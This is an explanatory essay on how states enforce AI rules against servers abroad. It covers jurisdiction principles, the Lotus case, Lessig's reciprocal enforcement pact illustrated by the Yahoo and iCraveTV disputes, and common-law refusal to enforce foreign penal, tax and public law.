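# Enforcing one state's AI rules on computers in another state

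## Who has legal power over a server

Cross-border enforcement of AI law concerns how a state can enforce its rules on an AI system when the computers that build or run it are in another country. The state's officials cannot enter a foreign data centre and switch off a machine, but they can fine the company if it keeps money within their reach, try to block the service at home, or ask the country where the computers are for help. Some lawyers and policy researchers have proposed making that help routine through a reciprocal agreement, in which each state helps enforce the other's rules. How much such an agreement could do depends on an older body of law about which state has power over what.

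A company based in state A might rent space in a data centre in state B, train a language model there, and serve customers in state C from the same building. Suppose C's regulator finds that the model gives users instructions that C's law forbids, and orders the company to change the model. B is the host state, where the servers are, and C is the regulating state, which wants to enforce its rule on servers elsewhere. The operator is the firm that runs the data centre, and it may be a separate company with its own home state.

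### Why the servers can stand so far away

In this field, compute means the processing capacity of specialised chips in data centres. Training compute goes into building a model and is measured in FLOP (individual arithmetic operations). Inference compute runs the finished model each time someone sends it a request. Both need buildings that are hard to hide. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* describes warehouses of chips that draw as much power as small cities.

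Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, points out that the legal thresholds written so far count only training compute. The EU's AI Act presumes "systemic risk" above 10^25 FLOP, and a US executive order (since revoked) required reports above 10^26, but neither attached any duty to inference. Yet a developer can also make a model more capable at inference, by having it reason for longer or try a problem many times. In Ansari's illustration, an ability that would take 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass might take only 10^24 in a model that works this way. C's regulator may therefore care as much about the machines that run the model for its citizens as about the machines that trained it, and the two sets of machines may be in different countries.

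A developer can train a model in a place far from users because nobody is waiting for a reply, as Uptime Intelligence's *Choosing an AI training venue* (2026) observes. The chips, however, must be near each other. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) puts the limit at a radius of about 50 km if signals are to cross the cluster and return within a millisecond, and concludes that the largest training runs are tied to one site. The developer still chooses that site and can later move to another. *Thomson* (2026), an account of training a model of that name, reports several rapid moves between one cloud provider's regions to find available capacity.

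Inference is more sensitive to distance, though less than one might expect. *AI Inference as Relocatable Electricity Demand* (Luo and Yang, 2026) models a request as travelling from the user to a nearby service node, and from there to a compute node that may be far away. The total delay is the trip to the service node, plus *m* round trips between the service node and the compute node, plus queueing and the calculation itself, and it has to stay within what the task tolerates. The delay caused by a distant compute node therefore grows with *m*. If each round trip takes 150 milliseconds, a question that needs only one is delayed by an amount few people would notice, while a task that needs twenty is delayed by three seconds. Overnight batch work can tolerate long delays, so it can run almost anywhere.

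Luo and Yang's model represents law as a 0 or 1 for each pairing of task and location. Where the law forbids the task, the request goes to the next cheapest location that qualifies. The simulation is stylised and does not use data from real providers, and Luo and Yang stress that moving a long conversation, with its stored context, costs more than moving a single question. Still, the 0 or 1 value fairly represents how an operator sees a host state. If B alone agrees to enforce C's rules, operators can move some of their business out of B.

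### Making a rule, judging a case, compelling obedience

Lawyers divide a state's power, or jurisdiction, into three kinds. Jurisdiction to prescribe is the power to make rules for people, property or conduct, which C's parliament uses when it passes an AI statute. Jurisdiction to adjudicate is the power to apply law to someone through a court or tribunal, which C's court uses when it hears the regulator's case against the company. Jurisdiction to enforce is the power to compel obedience, which C's officers use when they seize a bank account or a server. These definitions come from the *Restatement (Fourth)*, a summary of American foreign relations law by the American Law Institute. Ryngaert (2021) explains in *The Restatement and the Law of Jurisdiction* that the drafters keep the three apart because different rules govern each.

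A state may prescribe rules for something only if it has what the Restatement calls a "genuine connection" with it. Four kinds of connection are relevant to the example.

Territory is hard to apply in the example because all three states can appeal to it. B has the clearest claim, since the chips and the building are there, whoever owns them. C can point to the users who read the answers in C, and A can point to the decisions managers made at the head office in A. *Cyberspace, Sovereignty, Jurisdiction, and Modernism* (Trachtman, 1998) argued, against writers who thought the internet had made geography irrelevant, that people still act in some territory and still feel the effects in some territory.

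C's best ground for jurisdiction is the effects principle, which lets a state regulate conduct abroad that has a substantial effect at home, because C's complaint is that the model does harm in C. According to *Extraterritoriality* (Kamminga, 2020), the principle developed in American competition law and European authorities have since used it in cases involving Amazon, Apple, Facebook and Google, but states do not agree on its precise content. A and B can rely on it only to the extent that the model also does harm in their own territory.

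A's claim rests on the company's nationality, because a state may regulate its own companies wherever they act. The United States, for example, forbids American firms to bribe foreign officials. A can therefore tell the company how to train a model in B. If the data centre's operator comes from a fourth country, that country has a claim on the operator as well. Foreign companies run many of the world's data centres.

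Under what lawyers call the protective principle, a state may also regulate foreign conduct directed against its security or a few other basic interests. Espionage and counterfeiting are the textbook cases. Any of the three states could invoke the principle if someone used the model to forge its currency. For an ordinary rule about consumer safety or harmful speech the fit is poor, and Kamminga finds the conditions for using the principle ill-defined in any case. (Two further grounds, the nationality of the victim and the universal wrongness of crimes such as genocide, are at their firmest for terrorism and atrocity and add little here.)

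Ryngaert doubts that every territorial link is enough to give a state legal power, and asks whether the United States may regulate a foreign payment just because a bank cleared it in dollars through an American account. The same doubt would arise if the company had never offered its model in C and a few people there had gained access to it on their own.

When several states have good connections, all of them may regulate. Transnational Litigation Blog's *A Primer on Extraterritoriality* explains that no rule of customary international law ranks their claims. Under the earlier Restatement, of 1987, states had to weigh their interests against those of other states and hold back where regulation would be unreasonable. The Fourth Restatement dropped this as a requirement of international law because its drafters found too little state practice to support it. Ryngaert agrees that there is too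 little practice but thinks a duty of restraint may survive in more general principles, such as non-intervention and proportionality. For now, A may require the company to keep an answer that C requires it to remove, and the law of prescription has no rule for deciding which state must give way.

A state can claim the right to regulate a server without having control over it. In *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2025) write that whether a government's claim over a data centre has any practical effect depends on its power to enforce the claim, the company's cooperation and existing international agreements.

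### The Lotus judgment

The leading authority on the difference is the Lotus case. On 2 August 1926 the French mail steamer Lotus collided on the high seas with a Turkish collier, the Boz-Kourt, which sank, killing eight Turkish nationals. When the Lotus reached Constantinople, the Turkish authorities asked the French officer of the watch, Lieutenant Demons, to come ashore and give evidence, and then arrested him. A criminal court sentenced him to eighty days in prison and a fine. France protested, and the two governments agreed to submit the dispute to the Permanent Court of International Justice, the forerunner of the International Court of Justice.

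France argued that Turkey had to identify a rule of international law giving it jurisdiction over a foreigner's acts at sea. Turkey answered that it could prosecute unless a rule forbade it. In 1927 the Court found for Turkey by the casting vote of the Court's President.

The judges held that a state may not "exercise its power in any form in the territory of another State" unless custom or a treaty permits it. But Turkey had exercised its power in Turkey, and the judges found no general prohibition on a state applying its law at home to events abroad. They found that states had "a wide measure of discretion" to do so. They also accepted that Turkey could treat the offence as committed where its effects fell, on the Turkish ship, which the law likened to Turkish soil.

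Lawyers no longer accept all of this. Kamminga notes that the facts were odd and the vote was narrow, and argues that in practice states look for a sufficient connection before they prescribe rules, rather than assuming they may prescribe whatever no rule forbids. The prohibition on coercion abroad has lasted much better. Kamminga treats it as uncontroversial and describes enforcement without the host state's consent as absolutely unlawful.

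For AI, the most important detail of the Lotus case is that the ship put in at Constantinople. If it had sailed to Marseille instead, Turkey would have had the same criminal code and the same eight deaths, but it could not have arrested Lieutenant Demons. C's regulator faces the same limit. If the company keeps an office or a bank account in C, the regulator can fine it until it alters the model in B. All the coercion then takes place in C, but B may still resent the result, and governments sometimes protest against a foreign statute or summons because of the threat behind it. If the company keeps nothing in C, the rule is still valid, but the regulator has nobody to enforce it against.

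### Sovereignty and consent

The prohibition rests on the equality of states. Under an old Latin maxim, equals have no authority over one another, and in the Lotus judgment the Court derived the rules that bind states from their own free will. The complaint that C is violating B's sovereignty is therefore strongest if C sends agents into the data centre uninvited. It is much weaker against C's statute, because international law allows C to make rules about harm in C even when the cause is abroad.

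B's consent can make even startling arrangements lawful. Under a treaty between Britain and the Netherlands, a Scottish court sat on Dutch soil to try two Libyans for the bombing of an airliner over Lockerbie. The Netherlands consented to one trial, of named defendants on a known charge. A standing arrangement to enforce C's AI rules would commit B to more, since it would cover orders that C has not yet issued, perhaps under statutes that C has not yet passed.

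Trachtman describes sovereignty as "contingent", meaning that it is the set of powers a society decides to give its state at a given time, and that it deserves respect where it expresses what people want. This account rejects the idea that sovereignty is fixed and complete and that any foreign influence must injure it. On this view, B loses no sovereignty merely by lending its enforcement powers to C, because deciding how to use those powers is part of being sovereign. But the same view makes the quality of B's consent important. The people and companies in B who would be affected by C's rules had no vote on them, and B's government may have signed because it needed something else from C. In such a case, it is harder to decide whether B's signature answers the sovereignty objection than whether it makes the enforcement lawful.

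### Two ways a host state can help

An agreement between B and C binds the two states but does not by itself oblige anyone in the data centre to do anything, at least in the many countries where a treaty needs a statute before it binds private firms. The operator's duties come from B's domestic law, which lawyers call municipal law. B can change that law for C's benefit in two ways.

If B's privacy law, or a contract that B's courts would uphold, prevents the operator from acting on C's order, B can remove that obstacle. The operator may then obey without breaking the law at home, but B won't penalize it for refusing. If it refuses, C can rely only on whatever power it has over the company outside B.

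Alternatively, B can enforce on C's behalf through its own courts or agencies. International law leaves B plenty of room to do so. The American Society of International Law's *Jurisdictional, Preliminary, and Procedural Concerns* (2014), a chapter in a handbook for judges, explains that the United States may enforce a foreign judgment against assets on its own soil even if it could never have made rules for the parties itself, but may not seize property abroad to satisfy an American judgment. Similarly, B can act against a server on its soil when C cannot, even if B has no AI law of its own. This enforcement is limited in practice because an operator can cut off the power or close the company's account but usually cannot retrain the model. For that, someone has to get the company in A to do it.

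A protocol to the Council of Europe's Convention on Cybercrime provides for both direct dealings with companies and help from the host state. Article 7 covers providers disclosing a subscriber's details directly to another country's authorities. Under Article 8, those authorities ask the host state to give effect to their order. According to Eurojust's *Article 8 of the Second Additional Protocol to the Convention on Cybercrime* (2024), the protocol opened for signature in 2022 and covers evidence for criminal investigations. It therefore doesn't help a regulator who wants a model changed.

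B may instead pass a blocking law, a statute that forbids or penalises complying with or enforcing certain foreign orders. Britain did so in 1980 and the European Union in 1996, both in response to American laws that applied abroad. Even without such a statute, C's regulator may fail in B's courts. Common-law judges refuse by default to enforce another state's penal, tax or other public laws, so if B has a common-law system, it will have to pass a statute overriding that default before it can promise C that its judges will compel anyone.

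## Lessig's proposal that states enforce each other's internet rules

Legislators in a host state need a reason to pass a statute that makes their courts enforce another state's rules. The American legal scholar Lawrence Lessig suggested reciprocity in *Code: Version 2.0* (2006), a book about how law and software regulate the internet. Lessig, who had websites in mind, proposed that each state make the servers on its territory apply other states' rules to those states' citizens, and that the other states do the same in return.

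### Yahoo and iCraveTV

Yahoo, a Californian company, ran an auction site where people offered Nazi memorabilia. French law forbids displaying such objects, but the First Amendment to the US Constitution protects it. Two French associations, one against racism and one of Jewish students, sued Yahoo in Paris. Yahoo replied that its servers were in the United States, that its auctions were mainly for Americans, and that no technology would let it comply in full. In May 2000 Judge Jean-Jacques Gomez ordered Yahoo to block French users from the Nazi items, then appointed three experts to advise on how far that was possible.

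The County Court of Paris's *Interim Court Order* (2000), which Gomez issued that November, gives the experts' calculations. An association of French access providers reported that about 21% of connections used addresses that couldn't be identified as French, and a survey had found that 87% of home users were with its members. The experts estimated from these figures that Yahoo could identify some 70% of French visitors by internet address alone. Subscribers to America Online were among the rest, because their addresses all pointed to Virginia. Two of the experts thought Yahoo could identify nearly 90% if it also asked visitors with ambiguous addresses to declare their nationality. Lessig slightly overstates this figure as over 90%.

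The third expert, Vinton Cerf, objected that people could lie about where they were and that Yahoo would have to question visitors worldwide to find the French ones. Gomez was not persuaded, because Yahoo already showed French visitors advertisements in French, so it had some means of identifying them, and it could learn a buyer's delivery address before anything was shipped. He gave the company three months to comply, after which it would owe 100,000 francs a day.

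iCraveTV, a Toronto company founded by Bill Craig, streamed ordinary television over the web. Craig believed that Canadian law let him do so without permission, but American copyright law did not. To keep Americans out, the site asked visitors for a Canadian area code, and anyone who lacked one could copy it from the company's own telephone number on the page. The National Football League and other rights holders sued in Pittsburgh. On 8 February 2000 Judge Donald Ziegler issued an injunction against the service. According to Lessig, the company had 90 days to show that it could block Americans and promised to block 98% of them. Ziegler wanted all of them blocked, since every American who got through meant another breach of American law.

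The 98% was only a promise, and Craig told Salon (2000) that a commercial location tool had given him 57% accuracy. The two figures may measure different things, because the errors Salon describes involved Canadians with American internet accounts, whom the tool placed in the United States. A filter that makes this mistake shuts out Canadians without letting any Americans in. Ziegler's *iCrave order* (2000) required the company, if it started streaming again, to file monthly compliance reports and to hand over its server logs every week if the plaintiffs asked for them. But the company settled out of court and closed the site, according to InternetNews' *iCraveTV Settlement Shuts Down Site*. Craig went on to develop iWall, which Streaming Media's *Q&A With William Craig, President and CEO of iCraveTV* describes as a way of confining a stream to one country.

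Thousands of websites attacked the French ruling, but almost nobody noticed the American one. Lessig calls this reciprocal blindness. Americans saw censorship when a French judge interfered with an American auction, but nothing remarkable when an American judge interfered with Canadian television. Lessig thinks the American ruling was harsher, because the French judge, Gomez, accepted an imperfect filter and the American judge, Ziegler, did not. A bad translation may have added to the anger at the French ruling. Reidenberg (2005), in *Technology and Internet Jurisdiction*, points out that the English version Yahoo gave to an American court required "all necessary measures", although the French doesn't include the word "necessary". He thinks this turned a duty to make an honest effort into a duty to succeed.

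Neither dispute ended with the host state enforcing the foreign order. Yahoo asked a federal court in California to declare the French orders unenforceable, and in 2001 the judge agreed, on First Amendment grounds. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, reversed that judgment in *Yahoo! Inc. v. La Ligue Contre Le Racisme et L'Antisemitisme* (2006) and ordered the suit dismissed without settling the First Amendment question. Three of the eleven judges thought the dispute premature, and three others thought the California court had no power over the French associations. By then Yahoo had banned most such items from its auctions, for reasons it described as its own, and the French court had never imposed the penalty. The ban also applied to Americans, although Gomez had asked Yahoo only to keep the French out. A company that finds it hard to sort its visitors by country can apply the strictest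 country's rule to everyone.

### No law, one law or many laws

One alternative Lessig considers to this sort of improvisation is what he calls the no law rule, under which governments would leave the internet alone. John Perry Barlow, a former lyricist for the Grateful Dead, demanded this in a declaration of the independence of cyberspace on 8 February 1996. On the same day, the US president signed a statute against indecent material online. Lessig explains that Barlow was eloquent, but parents, musicians and law enforcement officials wanted Congress to act.

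The one law rule is the opposite outcome, in which a single powerful state applies its law everywhere. Lessig saw the United States moving that way. For instance, it expected foreign websites to follow American rules on children's privacy. But he doubted that other governments would accept this indefinitely. He expected the many laws rule to win instead, under which a server treats each visitor according to the law of the visitor's state.

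American law professors had disagreed for ten years about whether any of this was necessary or even feasible. Johnson and Post (1996), in *Law and Borders*, gave four reasons why laws usually apply only within a state's borders. A state has physical power over what lies inside it, the effects of most conduct are local, the people inside have some say in the law, and travellers can tell from the border that the rules are about to change. They argued that the internet had undermined all four. Minnesota's attorney general was already claiming authority over foreign gambling sites because Minnesotans could open them, and by the same reasoning Singapore or Iraq could claim authority over any American company with a website. They did not expect filters to help, because a determined user could make a connection appear to come from somewhere else. They proposed that the law treat cyberspace as a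 separate place, with rules made largely by the people who used it.

Jack Goldsmith's *Against Cyberanarchy* (1998) replied that internet users are still people in one territory dealing with people in another, as they had long done by post and telephone. He imagined a Seattle bookseller that sends a digital copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover* to a buyer in Singapore, where the book counts as pornography. He argued that Singapore may regulate the sale because of its effects there, and that if the seller then withdraws the book everywhere, this is a familiar side effect of one country's law on other countries.

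Post alone answered him in *Against "Against Cyberanarchy"* (2002). He granted that a single online sale might be no harder for lawyers than a mail-order sale, but argued that the number of sales changed the problem. On a map of every event in the world that affected Singapore, nearly all the marks in 1450 would have been in or around Singapore, and even in 1950 one could have traced its borders from them. On a map of online events, the marks would be scattered almost at random, so a rule that lets each state regulate whatever affects it would let every state regulate nearly everything. Post also recalled a judge who, in 1995, declined to hold an internet provider directly liable for automatically copying a subscriber's infringing messages. Copyright law seemed to require liability, but the same reasoning would have extended it to the operator of every server in the world that passed the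 messages on.

Lessig thinks both sides are partly right. National laws have long conflicted, but the conflicts used to affect mainly businesses that could afford to study two legal systems. With the internet, they began to affect ordinary people too.

Later events mostly contradicted Johnson and Post on filtering. Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues (2024) tested 10,000 of the most popular web domains as users in Cuba would see them and found that 546 were blocked by country. People can still disguise their location, but a website can usually find out enough to apply a national rule. Reidenberg concludes that once a company can filter by country, its decision not to do so legally amounts to a decision to deal with people there.

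### How the pact would work

The mechanism starts with the user. Lessig expected the internet to acquire an identity layer, a project then led by Microsoft, which would give each person a virtual wallet of credentials. Cryptography would let the holder prove one fact at a time, such as being over 21 or being a French citizen, without revealing a name. (He concedes in a note that, depending on the design, the system could reveal much more.)

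States would then agree by treaty on a public table, where each would list the rules it wanted to apply to its own citizens while they were elsewhere. France might list rules on Nazi material, and the United States might list rules on pornography for anyone under 18. Any server in the world could look the rules up.

Finally, each state would require the servers on its territory to apply the table. A California site that offered Nazi memorabilia would block a French citizen and admit an American. France, as the regulating state, would have issued its order in advance, and the United States, as the host state, would enforce it. Because the operator's duty would come from an American statute, an American judge would be applying American law, and the common-law rule against enforcing foreign public law should not bar enforcement.

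The scheme applies rules by citizenship, whereas the Paris court was concerned with both French nationals and anyone connecting from France. A Frenchwoman who had lived in New York for thirty years would still be subject to the French filter, while an American tourist in Paris could keep browsing the auctions. A state that wants to control what people see on its territory would therefore need a different entry in the table. That change would replace a credential the user carries with a guess about the user's location, which is what had troubled Cerf.

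Lessig illustrates the problem with gambling. Minnesota forbids it, so a gambling site in Minneapolis moves its server to Chicago and keeps its Minnesotan customers. Minnesota's attorney general persuades the courts of Illinois to act, and the server moves on to the Cayman Islands. Each move makes Minnesota's task harder, while its citizens reach the site as easily as before. With the identity layer in place, the site would check each visitor's credential and turn the Minnesotans away, and gamblers from other states would notice nothing. (Lessig uses American states for simplicity and says in a note that he has nation-states in mind.)

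No other state would do this just to help Minnesota. But New York may want to protect its citizens from companies that misuse personal data. It could keep Minnesotans off gambling servers in New York if Minnesota kept New Yorkers off servers in Minnesota that misuse personal data. The European Union and Utah could make the same kind of deal. The states need not agree about gambling or privacy, because each enforces the other's rule in return for having its own enforced.

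Lessig adds that American law already has a similar rule, under which a person may gamble online across state lines only if both states permit gambling. But the federal government has authority over the states and can prosecute. Nations have no such authority over them, and his chapter names no penalty for a nation that signs the pact and then neglects to inspect its servers.

### An illustrative calculation

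The numbers in this example are invented, because Lessig gives none for the bargain. Two states together host all the relevant servers. A state that joins gains 10 points multiplied by the share of servers in the other state, which it could not reach before. It loses 4 points multiplied by the share at home, to account for the cost of inspection and the business its operators lose. If *h* is the share at home, the state's net gain is 10(1 − *h*) − 4*h*, or 10 − 14*h*.

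If the servers are split evenly, each state nets 3, and both should sign. If one state hosts 90% of the servers, it nets 1 − 3.6 = −2.6, while the other nets 9 − 0.4 = 8.6. The large host will join only if someone compensates it. The other state gains enough to do this, because the two results add up to 6 whatever the split. Any payment between 2.6 and 8.6 leaves both states better off than they would be without a pact. The compensation could also be a trade concession or a security guarantee. With these weights, a state needs compensation once it hosts more than five sevenths of the servers, about 71%.

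The weights would differ between real states. A country whose economy depends on online casinos loses far more than 4 by turning customers away, and a government with few rules of its own gains much less than 10 from having them enforced abroad.

The members gain less if a third country, such as the Cayman Islands, stays out of the pact. Suppose it hosts 40% of the servers and the two members host 30% each. If no operators move, each member nets 3 − 1.2 = 1.8 instead of 3. Every operator that leaves a member for the third country reduces the members' gains further, because it takes its business along and puts its servers out of the pact's reach. Minnesotans could still gamble on Cayman servers unless the Caymans wanted something from Minnesota in return for enforcing its rules.

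### Objections to the pact

Lessig has mixed feelings about the scheme. He presents it mainly as a prediction, the natural compromise between two outcomes that governments will not accept. His strongest reservation is about undemocratic states. He says no democratic government should allow their wishes into the table, and contrasts this with Google's decision to give China a search engine that hid results about democracy and human rights. He is more relaxed about democracies because people who resent a restriction can campaign against it at home, and he would rather they won their freedom that way than received it from a technical accident.

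Somebody would have to decide which governments count as democratic, and Lessig does not say who. A member might also stop being a democracy years after its rules entered the table. The host states would then have to remove its rules despite its protests, and it could retaliate by dropping theirs.

Lessig also worries that governments would adopt more rules under the pact, because it would make national rules cheap to enforce everywhere. Governments adopt fewer rules when enforcement is expensive, and in his words "Liberty depends on the regulation remaining expensive." He concedes that this may be reason enough to oppose the pact. The objection applies even if every member is a model democracy.

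Lessig gives too little attention to the user. In his account, a person turned away by a site at least learns why, but Ablove and colleagues found that 88% of the domains blocked in Cuba gave no informative notice of the reason. Those blocks came from sanctions, not a pact, but they suggest that operators will not explain a block unless the table requires it. Citizens can hardly campaign against their own government's rule if they don't know it is the reason they were blocked.

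Applying the proposal to the example that opens Lessig's chapter may also violate the First Amendment. For the United States to keep its side of the bargain with France, Congress would have to forbid an American company to show lawful material to French visitors because of the viewpoint it expresses. The California judge in the Yahoo case held that the First Amendment barred enforcement of the French orders, and although the appeals court reversed the judgment, it did so on other grounds. A statute would not obviously fare better than a foreign order, since it would still restrict the company's own speech. The United States might have to leave speech out of the exchange, and the pact would then not cover the French rule at issue in the Paris lawsuit.

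### What carries over to AI

An AI company that answers a request is in much the same position as Yahoo's auction site. Requests often come from registered accounts, and the company can find out which state the user belongs to. Suppose C forbids AI models to give a certain kind of medical advice. A company running its model in B could refuse that advice to C's citizens and give it to everyone else, without retraining the model. The pact therefore keeps its main advantage when applied to AI, leaving aside the technical limits on where inference can run.

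The company that owns the chips may not know who the user is. In Luo and Yang's terms, the operator of a distant compute node may see only the service node that forwarded the request. B would have to place the duty on whichever company deals with the user, even if that company has no presence in B.

The rules are harder to apply than a ban on certain auction items. The Paris experts relied on sellers putting the word "Nazi" in their descriptions to attract buyers, and they accepted that Yahoo could not exclude an item whose owner had not mentioned its origin. A language model generates a new answer each time, with no seller to label it, so the company would have to judge every answer given to a citizen of C under C's law.

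A more serious limitation is that the pact lets a state restrict only its own citizens. That suits gambling, where Minnesota wants to protect Minnesotans from their own choices, but not a rule meant to stop people from using a model to attack others. If a citizen of B uses the model in B to break into a bank in C, C's entry in the table does not apply. To help, B would have to apply C's rule to B's own citizens, and Lessig designed the pact so that no state would have to do that.

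Lessig's proposal fits training even less well. A training run has no user whose citizenship a server could check. It also can't be lawful for one state's citizens and unlawful for another's, as an auction page can, because it either takes place or does not. If C wants the run stopped and B wants it to continue, only one can get its way, which returns them to the one law rule. They could agree to go by the developer's nationality instead, so that B held companies from A to A's rules on training. That might please A, but it would do nothing for C, which fears the harm.

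C could still use the pact after the training was over, by entering a rule that nobody may serve its citizens a model whose developer has not passed C's safety tests. Servers in B would then have to turn those citizens away. This would give developers that wanted C's customers a reason to take the tests, but a developer that did not want them, or that meant to keep the model for its own use, could still train whatever it liked.

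## Why common-law courts refuse to enforce foreign public law

Without a statute of the kind Lessig's pact requires, C's regulator has to ask B's judges to enforce C's rule. If B is a common-law country such as Britain, the United States or Australia, they will usually refuse. Common-law courts do routinely apply foreign private law. If an English buyer and a French supplier agree that French law governs their contract, an English judge will hear evidence about French law and use it to decide the dispute. But the judge will not impose France's criminal penalties or collect its taxes. It is less certain whether judges must also refuse to enforce every other kind of foreign public law, meaning law that governs the relations between a state and the people under its authority.

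According to the standard English textbook, *Dicey, Morris & Collins*, English courts have no jurisdiction over an action to enforce, "directly or indirectly", a foreign state's penal, revenue or other public law. The UK Supreme Court started from that statement in *Skatteforvaltningen v Solo Capital Partners LLP (in special administration) and others* (2023), a case about Danish tax.

Enforcement is direct when the foreign state sues under its own rule, for example to collect a tax. It is indirect when the claim takes another form but would have the same result. In an Irish case of 1950, the director of a Scottish company had stripped it of its assets so that it could not pay its taxes. The British tax authorities had the company wound up, and its liquidator sued the director in Dublin for the money. The judge dismissed the claim because the tax authorities were the only creditor and would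 have received everything left after costs.

Courts may still recognise a foreign public law, that is, take it into account as a fact when deciding something else. The Dublin judge could consider whether the director's scheme was a fraud on the tax authorities under Scots law, but he could not order the director to pay.

### How the rule developed

The rule's best-known sentence comes from *Holman v Johnson* (1775). A merchant living in Dunkirk sold tea there to Johnson, knowing Johnson meant to smuggle it into England. Johnson did not pay and argued the contract was illegal. Lord Mansfield, the Chief Justice, ruled for the merchant because the sale was complete in Dunkirk and the merchant had taken no part in the smuggling. He added that "no country ever takes notice of the revenue laws of another", but this did not affect the outcome, since the only revenue laws in the case were England's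 own. *Holman* is better evidence that English courts respect foreign private law, because Mansfield also said that the law of the place where people make a contract often governs it.

*Huntington v Attrill* settled what counts as a penal law. In June 1880 Collis Huntington lent $100,000 to a company at Rockaway Beach in New York. Later that month Henry Attrill, one of its directors, swore in a certificate that shareholders had paid in all of its $700,000 capital, though they had paid nothing. A New York statute made directors who signed such false certificates liable for the company's debts. The company failed, and Huntington won a New York judgment against Attrill, who by then lived in Canada. Huntington sued on the judgment in Ontario, and in Maryland he tried to reach shares that Attrill had transferred to his family. The defence in both places was that New York had imposed a penalty.

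The US Supreme Court decided the Maryland case for Huntington in 1892. It asked whether the statute punished a wrong to the public or gave a remedy to an injured individual. The statute was harsh on directors, but a creditor who used it was recovering his own debt. The Privy Council, hearing the Ontario case on appeal, reached the same result in *Huntington v Attrill* (1893). Both courts also held that the court asked to enforce a law decides for itself whether the law is penal. C therefore cannot get a fine enforced in B by calling it a civil charge.

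In the London judgment in *Huntington v Attrill*, Lord Watson treated as penal any breach of public law for which the state, or someone representing the public, can exact a money penalty. The American judges relied on an 1888 case that is even closer to AI regulation. Wisconsin had penalised an insurance company from another state for doing business in Wisconsin without filing a statement of its property and its past year's business. It won a judgment in its own courts, but the Supreme Court would not hear its suit to collect, because the company had injured no private person and the whole penalty would go to the state. A fine on an AI developer for failing to file a safety report would also go entirely to the state, for an offence that injured no private person.

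*Government of India v Taylor* (1955) settled that English courts would not enforce foreign taxes. An English company that ran electricity and trams in Delhi sold its whole business to the Indian government in March 1947. In April India passed a new tax law, under which it later claimed tax on the company's gain from the sale. By then the company was in liquidation in England. India argued that a member of the Commonwealth was not wholly foreign, and that liquidators had to provide for all of a company's debts. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, unanimously rejected both arguments. Lord Somervell added that considerable research had found no case, in any country, of one state's courts enforcing another's taxes.

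Judges have been less sure about laws that are neither penal laws nor tax laws. The leading English case is *Attorney General of New Zealand v Ortiz*, and Lord Denning set out its facts in the Court of Appeal in 1982. In 1972 a Maori man found a carved door in a swamp in New Zealand. Lance Entwistle, a London dealer, bought it, took it abroad without the required permit, and sold it to the collector George Ortiz. Ortiz later sent his collection to Sotheby's in London to be sold. Before the sale, New Zealand sued for the carving, claiming that the Crown had owned it since the illegal export.

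The judges in the case agreed on little, as the Court of Appeal later explained in *Government of the Islamic Republic of Iran v The Barakat Gallery Ltd* (2007). The trial judge, Staughton, thought that if public policy was the test, an English court had every reason to enforce New Zealand's law. One reason he gave was "the hope of reciprocity", the same motive Lessig relied on. The Court of Appeal reversed his decision. Lord Denning thought a law forfeiting exported art was an act of sovereign authority, which no foreign court should enforce. His two colleagues called the law penal, and one of them was inclined to doubt that any residual category of public law existed.

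New Zealand lost again in the House of Lords, on a narrower ground, in *Attorney General of New Zealand v Ortiz* (decided 1983, reported 1984). Under the statute, the Crown became the owner of the carving only when officials seized it, and they never had. The House declined to say whether the lower court's wider opinions were right, so Lord Denning's much-quoted view on public law is not binding.

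The Australian *Spycatcher* case (1988) gave the category firmer limits. Britain sued the Australian publishers of a memoir by Peter Wright, a former British intelligence officer, to enforce Wright's duty of confidence. The claim was formally private, based on contract and on the duties of someone trusted with secrets. The High Court of Australia refused to enforce it because the interest Britain was trying to protect was national security. The judges held that they would not enforce the "governmental interests" of a foreign state, meaning interests that arise from powers peculiar to government. This test is wider than the old one because it can defeat a contract claim, but also narrower because many public laws serve no such interest.

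New Zealand's judges took a different view of the same book. In *Attorney-General for the United Kingdom v Wellington Newspapers Ltd* (1988), Sir Robin Cooke thought it "anachronistic" for courts to deny themselves the power to protect a friendly state's security. The English courts have moved towards the Australian view. When Equatorial Guinea and its president sued people they accused of backing a failed coup, the Court of Appeal rejected the claim. It found that the claimants were asserting a sovereign right, because defending the state is a task for governments.

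### The reasons for refusing, and what a treaty does to them

In the India case, Lord Keith suggested that a state which enforces its tax abroad extends its sovereign power into another state's territory. This only partly resembles what the Lotus judgment prohibits, because a British judge and British bailiffs would enforce the tax, which international law permits. The refusal is therefore a default that Britain's courts have adopted. Lord Keith said that it gave way to a "treaty or convention", since C is no longer intruding if B has agreed to enforce C's orders.

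Lord Keith's alternative explanation was that enforcing only the foreign laws judges approved of would risk embarrassment, because each refusal could offend a foreign government. The American judge Learned Hand had made this argument in 1929, and American courts still favour it. Lord Lloyd-Jones, who gave the UK Supreme Court's judgment in the Danish case, found it unsatisfactory because British judges already have to criticise foreign governments when they decide asylum and extradition cases.

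A treaty only partly resolves the worry about embarrassment. By signing, B's government accepts C's laws in general, but agreements on legal assistance usually let the host state refuse a request that offends its public policy. If B's judges apply that exception, they again judge C's laws. This could easily happen with AI, since C might later pass a rule about what models may say about its government. The two states could limit the problem by listing the rules they will enforce, as Lessig's table would, or by letting a minister decide whether to refuse a request.

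American judges also argue that relations with other states belong to the executive and Congress. Canada faced this objection when it sued tobacco companies in New York over a smuggling scheme, seeking the taxes it had lost and the cost of policing the border. A federal appeals court rejected both claims in 2001. It found no sign that Congress had meant the racketeering statute Canada relied on to override the rule against enforcing foreign tax law, and it refused to treat the cost of enforcing a tax separately from the tax itself.

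An agreement between the two governments answers this objection, but only as far as its terms go. The tax treaty between the United States and Canada provides for help with collection, but not generally against the requested state's own citizens and companies. A similar clause in an AI agreement would prevent C from using the agreement against B's own developers. C could still try other remedies in British courts, because the UK Supreme Court held in the Danish case that assistance treaties give states extra powers without removing the remedies they already had.

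### Claims that fall outside the rule

In *Barakat*, Iran sued a London gallery for 18 antiquities that it said looters had dug up in the Jiroft region. The trial judge held that Iran had not proved ownership and that its law was in any case penal and public. The Court of Appeal reversed both holdings. A 1979 Iranian law required people who found antiquities to hand them over and expect at most a reward, so the court concluded that Iran owned them and could sue for their return like any other owner. Iran's statute did not require seizure for ownership, unlike the statute in New Zealand's case, which failed because the state became the owner only on seizure.

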